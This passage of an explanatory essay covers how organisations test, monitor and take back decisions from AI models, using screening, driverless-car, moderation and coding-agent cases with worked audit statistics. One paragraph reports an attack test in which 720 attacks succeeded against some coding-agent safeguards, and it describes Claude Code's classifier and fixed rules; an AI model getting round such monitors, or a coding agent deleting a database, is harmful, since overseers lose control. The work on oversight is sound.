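*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study that used software as an extra reader. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the software's result. If the software's score exceeded a set level, the case went to a meeting of radiologists, even if neither reader had flagged it. This arrangement did better than the conventional one. A cancer that the software missed did no extra harm, because two radiologists had still read the image.

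The same paper reports that Transpara, the product used in the Danish programme, correctly classifies most cancers found at screening and about half of interval cancers. The share of interval cancers matters most for an extra reader, while a reader working alone mainly needs to catch the cancers that screening already finds. The evidence from AutoPap's rechecking had the same limit, because it covered only slides that people had passed as normal.

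People's behaviour changes too. The radiologists in ScreenTrustCAD never saw the software's answers, so they could not rely on them, but a radiologist who knows a woman's score is low may look less carefully. In Utah, a physician who approves every renewal in phase one will later see only a sample. Public Citizen objects in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that human review becomes occasional instead of continuous in such designs. Someone who sees one renewal in twenty is also less likely to notice that the AI repeats a mistake. Agreement rates from phase one are therefore weak evidence of how well the physicians will catch errors in phase three.

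### What an average leaves out

A traffic-light detector can do well in one country and badly in another. Bloomfield and colleagues cite a test in which a detector scored 0.85 on German images, 0.51 on American ones and 0.55 on Brazilian ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The average, about 0.64, understates its performance on the German images and overstates it on the other two sets.

Averages also combine errors that differ in importance. A car with a map of the traffic lights can treat a light it fails to detect as red and stop, but the map doesn't protect it if it mistakes red for green. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest making a separate claim about how often the car mistakes red for green, in addition to one about overall performance.

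Misses may also fall repeatedly on the same people. In one video benchmark, a pedestrian-tracking program detected 75.6% of pedestrians' appearances in individual frames, but it missed 21.9% of the people for most of the time they were in view. If the misses were random, the program would soon detect nearly everyone, since each person appears in many frames. Instead, the chance of a miss was far higher for some people than the average of 24%, and a second look by the same program helped them little.

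A model may also have learned a pattern that holds only in its test images. The National Academies describe a program that distinguished bears from dogs partly by the snow in the background. It could score well on similar photographs and fail on a bear standing in grass. Testers can look for this by changing the background and checking whether the answer changes.

The committee recommends dividing the operating domain into scenarios and setting a lower error limit where a mistake would do more harm. A separate team should decide what test data to collect, because the model's builders may leave the same gap in the test data as in the training data. This is more work than calculating one average, and some scenarios will contain very few cases. But a company with only nine cases of a dangerous scenario should find that out before it promotes the model.

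### How large a test?

Suppose a company will accept a model only if it misses at most 1 in 1,000 dangerous cases. By the rule of three, the company needs to test the model on about 3,000 dangerous cases without a miss. If one live case in 200 is dangerous, the company has to collect about 600,000 live cases to find that many. If the harm is ten times as bad and the company therefore tolerates a tenth of the miss rate, it needs about 6 million live cases.

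Other evidence can shorten the test. Bloomfield and colleagues describe a method called conservative Bayesian inference, which starts from an assessor's partial belief and fills in the rest pessimistically. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a model fails at most once in 10,000 cases, and wants to be 95% confident that it fails at most once in 1,000. The pessimistic assumption is that the rate is exactly 1 in 10,000 if the belief is right, and only just above 1 in 1,000 if it is wrong. After n cases without a failure, the assessor's confidence is:

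0.9 × 0.9999^n / (0.9 × 0.9999^n + 0.1 × 0.999^n)

This method reaches 95% confidence after about 830 cases, compared with 3,000 under the rule of three. An assessor who starts with only 10% confidence needs about 5,700. The method is useful if the initial confidence comes from separate evidence, such as tests of individual components, but if it comes from the developer's optimism, the method only gives the company a way to justify a short test.

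A large test can also provide very little evidence. Anthropic's classifier had almost nothing to stop in Trajectory Labs' test of 720 attacks, because the Claude models resisted nearly all of them on their own. The same attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with full access and 5.83% of the time in Auto-review mode. Codex's safeguards therefore had about 137 successful attacks to prevent, and they prevented roughly 70% of them. The test provided useful evidence about OpenAI's safeguards but almost none about Anthropic's classifier, even though Anthropic's result looked better.

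A company can reasonably test less beforehand if, like a mail provider, it will notice most errors quickly and can undo them. Suppose a model handles 10,000 cases a day and makes one serious error in every 1,000. Staff will have 10 errors to fix if they notice on the first day, but 3,650 if they notice after a year. Both conditions have to hold, because users of a coding agent will notice a deleted database at once but may not be able to restore it.

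### Handing over only some cases

An organisation can also limit the model to the cases it classifies well. In selective classification, the model decides the cases where its confidence is high enough and passes the rest to someone else, as in the Danish simulation that left only the clearest mammograms to software.

A confidence threshold ignores how good the other judge is. Some cases are hard for the model and even harder for a person. Learning to defer, a branch of machine learning, takes both into account by giving the model one extra label, which means "pass this to the expert". As *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) sets out the problem, a wrong answer from the model costs 1 and a right one costs nothing. Deferring costs α if the expert is wrong, plus a fee β for the expert's time in either case. Training looks for the lowest average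 cost, so the ideal model defers a case x when:

α × P(expert wrong | x) + β < P(model wrong | x)

Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.02, and a mail server receives equal numbers of three kinds of message. The error rates are invented:

| Message | Model wrong | Analyst wrong | Cost of deferring | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice from a new supplier | 10% | 5% | 0.07 | Analyst |
| Newsletter in a foreign language | 30% | 40% | 0.42 | Model |
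| Copy of a known attack | 2% | 1% | 0.03 | Model |

The ideal rule has an average cost of 0.13 per message, and the model alone 0.14. A rule that defers whenever the model is less than 80% sure sends only the newsletters to the analyst, who is worse at them, and costs 0.18. Adding a person in the wrong place is therefore worse than not adding one. (A real filter would also give misses a higher cost than false alarms.)

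Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed how to use examples of an expert's decisions to train a classifier together with a rejector, which decides when to defer to the expert. The number of errors is hard to minimise directly because a slight change to the model usually leaves it unchanged, so they minimised a smooth function that extends the one most classifiers already use. They proved that, with enough data and a flexible enough model, this leads to the best rule for when to defer and what to predict otherwise.

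Recent experiments use real people's judgements, but not yet in conditions much like a clinic's. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) used labels people had given to small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. The researchers divided the labels into three groups, treated each group as one expert, and added errors so that each expert was reliable on only four of the ten kinds. Their method chose substantially more accurate experts than a simple rule that deferred when confidence was below 50% and picked an expert at random. But none of the three experts was reliable on dogs, so deferring a picture of a dog could not help much.

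The theory assumes that the expert's error rate stays the same whichever cases the model defers, and that the true answers are known. Both assumptions often fail in practice. A screener who receives only difficult slides may become more alert, or may tire sooner. If developers use the expert's decisions as the truth, the expert is never wrong by definition, and the model learns to defer whenever its own chance of error exceeds the fee for deferring. An organisation has to measure both the expert and the model on each kind of case before it can divide the work between them sensibly.

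### Decisions that should stay with a person

Some people think a person should make certain decisions even if a model would make fewer mistakes. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it significantly affects them. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that a computed risk score may not be the determining factor in deciding whether an offender can safely be supervised in the community. Shany, in *From digital rights to international human rights*, calls this an emerging right to a human decision maker.

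*The right to human decision* distinguishes three forms the right could take: people could appeal a machine's decision to a human reviewer, opt out of machine decisions beforehand, or have machines excluded from certain decisions entirely. Doctronic's patients can already opt out, since they can ask for a physician at any point.

The best argument for a right to a human decision is that a person can listen to a reason nobody anticipated and change their mind. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, recounts the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance because of an error in an automated background check. The error was discovered only because a conscientious official looked into it. A lower average error rate would not have helped her once the check had gone wrong.

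A person can also be held responsible, which is a practical concern in the Utah pilot. Under the pilot agreement, the state will not discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on an AI renewal. Patients keep their right to sue, but Doctronic stated in its terms of service that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited damages to the greater of $200 or six months of fees. In May 2026 the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed deleting the first clause and lifting the limit for renewals. The maker of IDx-DR, by contrast, accepts liability by contract. A regulator can require makers to do this before promotion, so accountability alone does not require a person to make every decision.

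Huq considers four possible grounds for a general right to a human decision: accuracy across the population, a person's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, the quality of the reasoning, and effects on society. He finds none of them sufficient and proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead. Insisting on human decisions can also harm people. In 2018, under pressure from residents, Flint, Michigan, gave up a model that was very good at locating defective water pipes. The city went back to having people choose where to look, and they found far fewer. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* adds that human review of even a simple algorithm tends to produce more mistakes.

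In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adams-Prassl (2026) concludes that Europe's version of this right has failed at every purpose he examines, from accuracy to dignity. He still wants people involved in individual decisions, and also before, after and above them.

Huq writes about decisions by governments, but one of his limits is useful in all eight cases. He would keep machines out of decisions that call for moral judgement or have no measurable outcome to predict. Whether a retina is diseased is a question of fact, and if software answers it better, keeping a doctor on principle means more people lose their sight. But judging whether a post is hate speech or satire depends partly on values, so even the error rate depends on whose judgement counts as correct. In such cases, people have a good reason to want a human hearing even if the reviewer is no more accurate than the model.

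That reviewer needs the time and authority to overturn the model's decision. If a moderator confirms an account ban in five seconds because the software recommended it, nobody has considered the user's side, even though a human formally made the decision.

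## When to hand the decision back

Once a model is promoted, much of the kind of evidence that justified promoting it stops arriving. During shadow use, a rule or person also judged every case, so any disagreement could expose a mistake. After promotion, the model's false alarms are still noticed, because someone reviews the cases it stops or the people affected complain. But usually nobody checks the cases it passes, so a miss is discovered only if it does harm and someone traces the harm back to it.

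Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, discuss software that would report normal chest X-rays with no radiologist involved, which British rules do not yet allow. Hospitals would lose the audits that now reveal discrepancies in radiologists' reports. Reports of harm would be a poor substitute, because staff rarely report problems with medical devices. Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists read a random selection of the X-rays the software has labelled normal.

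The labels that do arrive after promotion can make a classifier look worse than it is. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) describes models whose easiest cases tend to lose their labels, leaving mostly hard cases to judge them by. In simulations, this understated a model's performance by up to 20%, which might be enough for a hospital to scrap a good model.

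A model's advice can also change the outcome. If a sepsis alert prompts a doctor to treat an infection early, the patient may never develop sepsis, and the alert then looks false. According to *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023), a monitor that ignores this can raise too many alarms or too few. One correction weights each case based on how likely clinicians were to choose the treatment the patient received. To estimate that likelihood, the hospital has to study its clinicians for a while after the model's release, before monitoring can begin.

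### How many passed cases to audit

The basic remedy is to draw a random sample of passed cases and establish the right answer for each one without relying on the model. Suppose 0.1% of the cases a model passes are dangerous, and a fault doubles this to 0.2%. In an audit of 1,000 passed cases, the organisation would expect one miss before the fault and two after it. If it sounds an alarm at four misses, the Poisson distribution gives the chance of an alarm after the fault:

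1 − e^(−2) × (1 + 2 + 2²/2 + 2³/6) ≈ 0.14

| Passed cases audited | Misses expected before the fault | Misses expected after | Alarm at | Chance of detecting the fault | Chance of a false warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 14% | 1.9% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 20 | 18 | 70% | 1.4% |

The larger audit detects the fault more reliably because random variation grows only with the square root of the expected count. With one miss expected, a typical random swing is about one miss, and the fault adds only one. With ten expected, a typical swing is about three, and the fault adds ten.

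The organisation has to fix its sampling method and alarm level before it sees the results. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) derives guarantees for audits of items that a filter has excluded, but those guarantees no longer hold if someone chooses the filter after looking at the audit's labels. An organisation that audits two thresholds and keeps the one with the better result therefore needs a fresh sample to measure how well that threshold performs.

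Auditors can learn more from the same number of cases by sampling doubtful ones more heavily. Suppose a model passes 100,000 cases, 100 of them dangerous, and 80 of those 100 are among the 10,000 cases with scores closest to the threshold. The auditors could check 500 cases from that group and 500 from the other 90,000, then scale each result to the size of its group. Their estimate of the number of dangerous cases would be about as precise as one from 1,900 cases drawn at random.

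*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) tested a more elaborate version on six datasets. With 100 labels, it was about nine times as efficient as random sampling on images of handwritten digits. It was only 1.65 times as efficient on a small set of breast cancer data, and a simpler method did better on some datasets. Whatever the method, auditors should keep sampling cases that the model confidently passed, because a new kind of attack may get a very safe score and an audit of only doubtful cases would miss it.

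An audit on this scale measures misses but prevents very few of them. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) uses random checking as a baseline for keeping the share of uncorrected errors below a limit. People would have to check 99% of a model's decisions at random to guarantee a limit of 1%, however bad the model is. An organisation that audits far less needs to decide beforehand what it will do when the audit finds a problem.

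### Adding up small excesses

An alarm that checks each week's audit separately may never go off during a run of slightly bad weeks. A cumulative-sum chart combines the weekly results. *Control charts*, iTeh Standards' summary of the international standard, describes the principle as subtracting a reference value from each observation and adding up the differences.

Suppose an organisation audits 2,000 passed cases a week. It expects two misses when the model is working normally and four if the miss rate has doubled, so it uses a reference value of three. Each week it adds the number of misses to a running total and subtracts three. If the result is negative, it resets the total to zero so that a long run of good weeks can't hide a later decline. The organisation sounds an alarm when the total reaches six.

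| Week | Misses found | Misses minus 3 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | +1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 5 | +2 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | +1 | 4 |
| 6 | 5 | +2 | 6 (alarm) |

With these settings, the chart takes about six weeks on average to detect a doubling and gives a false alarm about once every eight years. A rule that reacted only to seven misses in a single week would take about nine weeks and give nearly twice as many false alarms. It would also not have detected the decline in the table.

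*Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) recommends such charts to hospitals and distinguishes ordinary variation from an unexpected change in the system. The chart can show that an unexpected change is likely, but staff still have to find the cause. Accuracy may fall because the hospital is treating different patients or because the same symptoms now mean something different, and each cause needs a different repair.

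### What can trigger a reversal

A measured error rate is the most direct trigger for handing the decision back, but it is slow to reveal a problem. Even with 2,000 audited cases a week, a doubled miss rate goes unnoticed for more than a month on average, and longer if the correct labels arrive late.

A single severe event is a faster trigger and needs no audit. Two of Utah's later pilots use this trigger, and Cruise lost its permits after one crash. But one event is weak evidence of the model's error rate. A model that makes one grave mistake per million cases will make about ten in ten million, even if it is far safer than the people it replaced. This trigger is therefore better suited to a short pause and an investigation than to permanently returning the decision to people.

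An organisation can monitor a model's inputs and outputs without knowing the right answers. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, researchers ran cumulative-sum charts on the findings of chest X-ray software, adjusted for patients' age and sex, to detect when it began reporting a finding too often or too rarely. Such monitoring doesn't measure accuracy, which may hold steady when the mix of patients changes or fall while the outputs look normal. Records should also be kept for longer than an investigation takes. In this study the raw data were kept for only 30 days, and at one site the researchers extracted them too late to analyse them again.

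A new version of the model should start in shadow use while the old version keeps deciding. The FDA's predetermined change control plans work roughly this way, since an update that fails its tests can't be released under the plan. Other changes should also prompt a new test, and staff often know about them in advance. Feng and colleagues advise the people who monitor a model to follow hospital news, because a new treatment guideline can make the model's predictions wrong.

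Repeated blocks or appeals are easy to count, but they mainly help detect a model that has become too strict, because people rarely appeal a decision to let something through.

An expiry date ends a model's authority to decide even if nobody is monitoring the model. Doctronic's agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) had one. But the date doesn't depend on how well the model performs, so an organisation could let a good model lapse or renew a bad one out of habit.

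### How much to take back

A reversal can apply to one case, one category, one place or the whole system. The smallest scope that covers the fault is usually best, because the model may still make the better decisions elsewhere. The table groups the eight cases by scope, with clinical software in two rows.

| Case | What returned the decision, or could return it | Scope | Numerical trigger published in advance? |
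|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filters | A faulty new version | The whole service, back to an earlier version | No |
| Pap smears (AutoPap) | A slide the machine could not process | One slide | No |
| Mammograms | No condition reported | None stated | No |
| Sepsis alerts (Epic) | The hospital's own choice | One hospital | No |
| Eye screening (IDx-DR) | Unreadable photographs | One patient | No |
| Prescriptions (Doctronic) | Conflicting answers, a request for a physician, or expiry | One case, or the whole pilot | Only the expiry date |
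| Driverless cars | A severe crash (Cruise), a supplier's request (Aurora), repeated entries into work zones (Waymo) | A state, a truck's driver's seat, or freeways | No |
| Moderation (2020) | Reviewers' return to work | Whatever they had time to review | No |
| Coding agents (Claude Code) | Three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session | One session | Yes |

Of the eight cases, only the coding agent has a published performance limit at which decisions are handed back automatically. Anthropic bases that limit on how many actions the classifier blocks, not how many it misses. No case has a published miss rate at which people or rules would take over again.

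Returning individual cases to a physician does not make up for this, although the Utah Department of Commerce (2026) stressed that safeguard in its reply to the medical board. If the AI wrongly classifies a case as simple, it renews the prescription, and the patient may have no reason to object.

Utah also shows why the terms should say who may invoke them. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, the medical board considered itself best placed to judge whether a renewal met the standard of care. The board had the strongest safety objections, whether or not they were right, but it could only recommend a suspension.

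### Whether the fallback still works

Handing a decision back helps only if whoever made it before can still do the job. The best-known evidence that people may lose this ability comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious growths on the screen during the examination.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The same 19 doctors performed both sets, and each had already done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

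Before the doctors began using the AI, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, when working without it, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The difference was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to the AI become less attentive when it is off.

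The study was not randomised, and other things changed at the same time. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more rushed or tired. Poland had suspended its screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the free time to take more patients from their waiting lists. Osmani also doubts that someone with 27 years' experience would lose a skill in three months.

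Another result from the study supports the critics. With the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the 28.4% from before the AI was introduced. If the AI helps, as many trials have found, the patients or working conditions had probably changed too. The number of advanced adenomas per examination barely changed, so the doctors may have missed mostly less dangerous growths. In a later reply to critics, the researchers called their work hypothesis-generating.

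Later studies have not found the same loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
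| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed. But for the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, which would be nearly as large as the Polish fall.

*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial, describes a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues of more than 4,700 matched colonoscopies at one centre. Doctors' detection rates without AI did not decline, and they improved among doctors whose rates were high from the start. The team included developers of the AI system, and gains from three years of ordinary practice could have hidden some loss of skill.

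Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The effect may fade once the AI is gone, and if so, the first days after a reversal are the riskiest. The doctors in these studies performed every colonoscopy themselves, with or without AI. None of the studies covers the harder case, in which a model takes over the work of a moderator or screener, who may then not do it at all for years.

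*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) cites a survey in which 77% of American physicians feared losing skills through reliance on AI. But some skills stop being necessary. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) quotes the surgeon Nabil Chehade, who once feared that colleagues trained in keyhole surgery would be unable to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he says, they no longer need to. His example is reassuring if the new method comes with its own way of handling failures. An organisation that plans to call in people when a model fails has to keep those people able to do the work.

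### Staff, rules and practice

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the Polish study, see a shift of attention to other tasks as harmless provided that hospitals preserve the skills they need when the AI fails. They recommend scheduled practice without the AI, and separate measurements of how doctors perform with it and without it.

The audit can provide some of this practice. Nash and colleagues warn that radiologists who see only abnormal X-rays may lose their sense of what a normal one looks like, and suggest giving them a random share of normal cases. People who read the audit sample see those normal cases and also produce labels. But the sample will contain very few dangerous cases, perhaps two in 2,000, so the organisation should mix in known ones and measure how many the readers catch.

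People also need time to do the work. If a company keeps five reviewers for a task that used to occupy fifty and then hands every decision back to them, they will either fall behind or stop reading carefully. The company can test for this in a drill by switching the model off for a day at one site and measuring how long people need to take over, how large the backlog gets and how many test cases they miss.

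Rules go out of date, so the safest ones to fall back on are those that never stopped running. In Claude Code, for example, the fixed rules described in Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* run before the classifier, so they still work if it fails. A company that wants to keep a retired rule as a fallback can run it on last month's cases, without acting on the results, to see how much it would have missed.

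### When going back does more harm

An organisation that checks often will sometimes get a false warning by chance. If it audits 1,000 passed cases a month and accepts a 1.9% chance of a false warning each time, it has about a one in five chance of at least one false warning in a year. If it does this separately for 20 categories, it should expect between four and five false warnings a year.

A higher alarm level reduces false alarms but delays the real ones. *KAISEN* (2026) tested cumulative-sum charts on 48 simulated runs covering 16 diseases, with a deliberate change partway through each run. Doubling the alarm level cut false alarms from 59 to 11, while detected changes fell only from 41 to 38. The average delay among the detected changes roughly doubled, from 1.5 to 2.9 monitoring periods. The higher level is a good choice if each false alarm closes a service, but perhaps not if a false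 alarm only leads someone to check more cases.

Even a correct alarm that the model has gotten worse doesn't always justify going back to the old rule. The mail company's model missed 50 of 500 malicious messages, and its old rule missed 200. If the model starts missing 100, the company has a fault to repair, but going back to the rule would double its misses. It should investigate the fault and go back only if the model seems likely to miss more than 200, or if the new misses are much more harmful than the old ones.

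This is a reason to set two alarm levels, one that triggers an investigation and another, based on how well the fallback performs, that triggers a return to the fallback. An exception is a fault that could grow quickly while people investigate, such as an attack that many criminals can copy. Briefly returning to a somewhat worse fallback may then do less harm than keeping the classifier during the investigation.

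### Specimen terms for one system

In this invented example, a parcel airline uses a classifier to look for undeclared lithium batteries in X-ray images, because a battery fire can destroy an aircraft. Each of its three depots handles 12,000 parcels a day, and about 1% of parcels contain such a battery. Human screeners used to catch 70% of these batteries, and the model caught 90% in tests. So about 0.3% of the parcels that screeners passed contained a battery, compared with about 0.1% of those the model passes.

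| Trigger | Limit | What goes back to screeners |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly audit: staff open 2,000 randomly chosen passed parcels | Running total reaches 6, with a reference value of 3 | Nothing yet, but staff open 5,000 more within a week |
| Follow-up audit | 15 or more batteries in the 5,000 parcels | All parcels |
| Severe event | One battery fire in a parcel the model passed | Parcels of that kind at every depot, for at least 72 hours |
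| Change in inputs | A new scanner, or a shift of more than 2 percentage points in the share of parcels passed in a day | All parcels at that depot |
| New model version | Any change to the model | Nothing: the old version decides until the new one has completed two weeks of shadow use and caught at least as many of 1,000 known batteries |
| Appeal | A sender disputes a held parcel | That parcel |
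| Repeated appeals | 20 successful appeals in a week about one kind of goods | That kind of goods |
| Expiry | 31 December 2027, unless the safety committee renews the terms | All parcels |

The limit of 15 comes from the screeners' miss rate, since 0.3% of 5,000 is 15. If the model's misses have risen to 0.4% of passed parcels, the follow-up audit will return the decision to the screeners about 90% of the time. If they have risen only to 0.2%, the model is still better than the screeners, and the audit will return the decision only about 8% of the time.

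Nadia Brandt, the head of cargo safety, can invoke any of these terms. She can also take back any part of the decision for 72 hours on her own judgement, even if no limit has been reached. A named deputy has the same power when she is off duty. The staff who open the parcels report their findings directly to her. Neither the model's developers nor the sales director can overrule her.

The airline keeps eight trained screeners. At ten seconds an image and six hours a day each, they can read about 17,000 images a day, enough to cover one depot but only about half of the network. If the decision goes back to the screeners across the network, the parcels they can't get to travel by road, where a fire is less dangerous. Every week the screeners read the audit images before anyone opens the parcels, along with 100 images of known batteries. If they catch fewer than 65% of the known batteries over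 a month, they get more training, and until they improve, any parcels taken back from the model also go by road.

The model can resume making a decision once Brandt has recorded the cause of the failure and the repaired version has passed the test for new versions. After a false alarm, she can return the decision to the model the same day if she records why she considers the alarm false.
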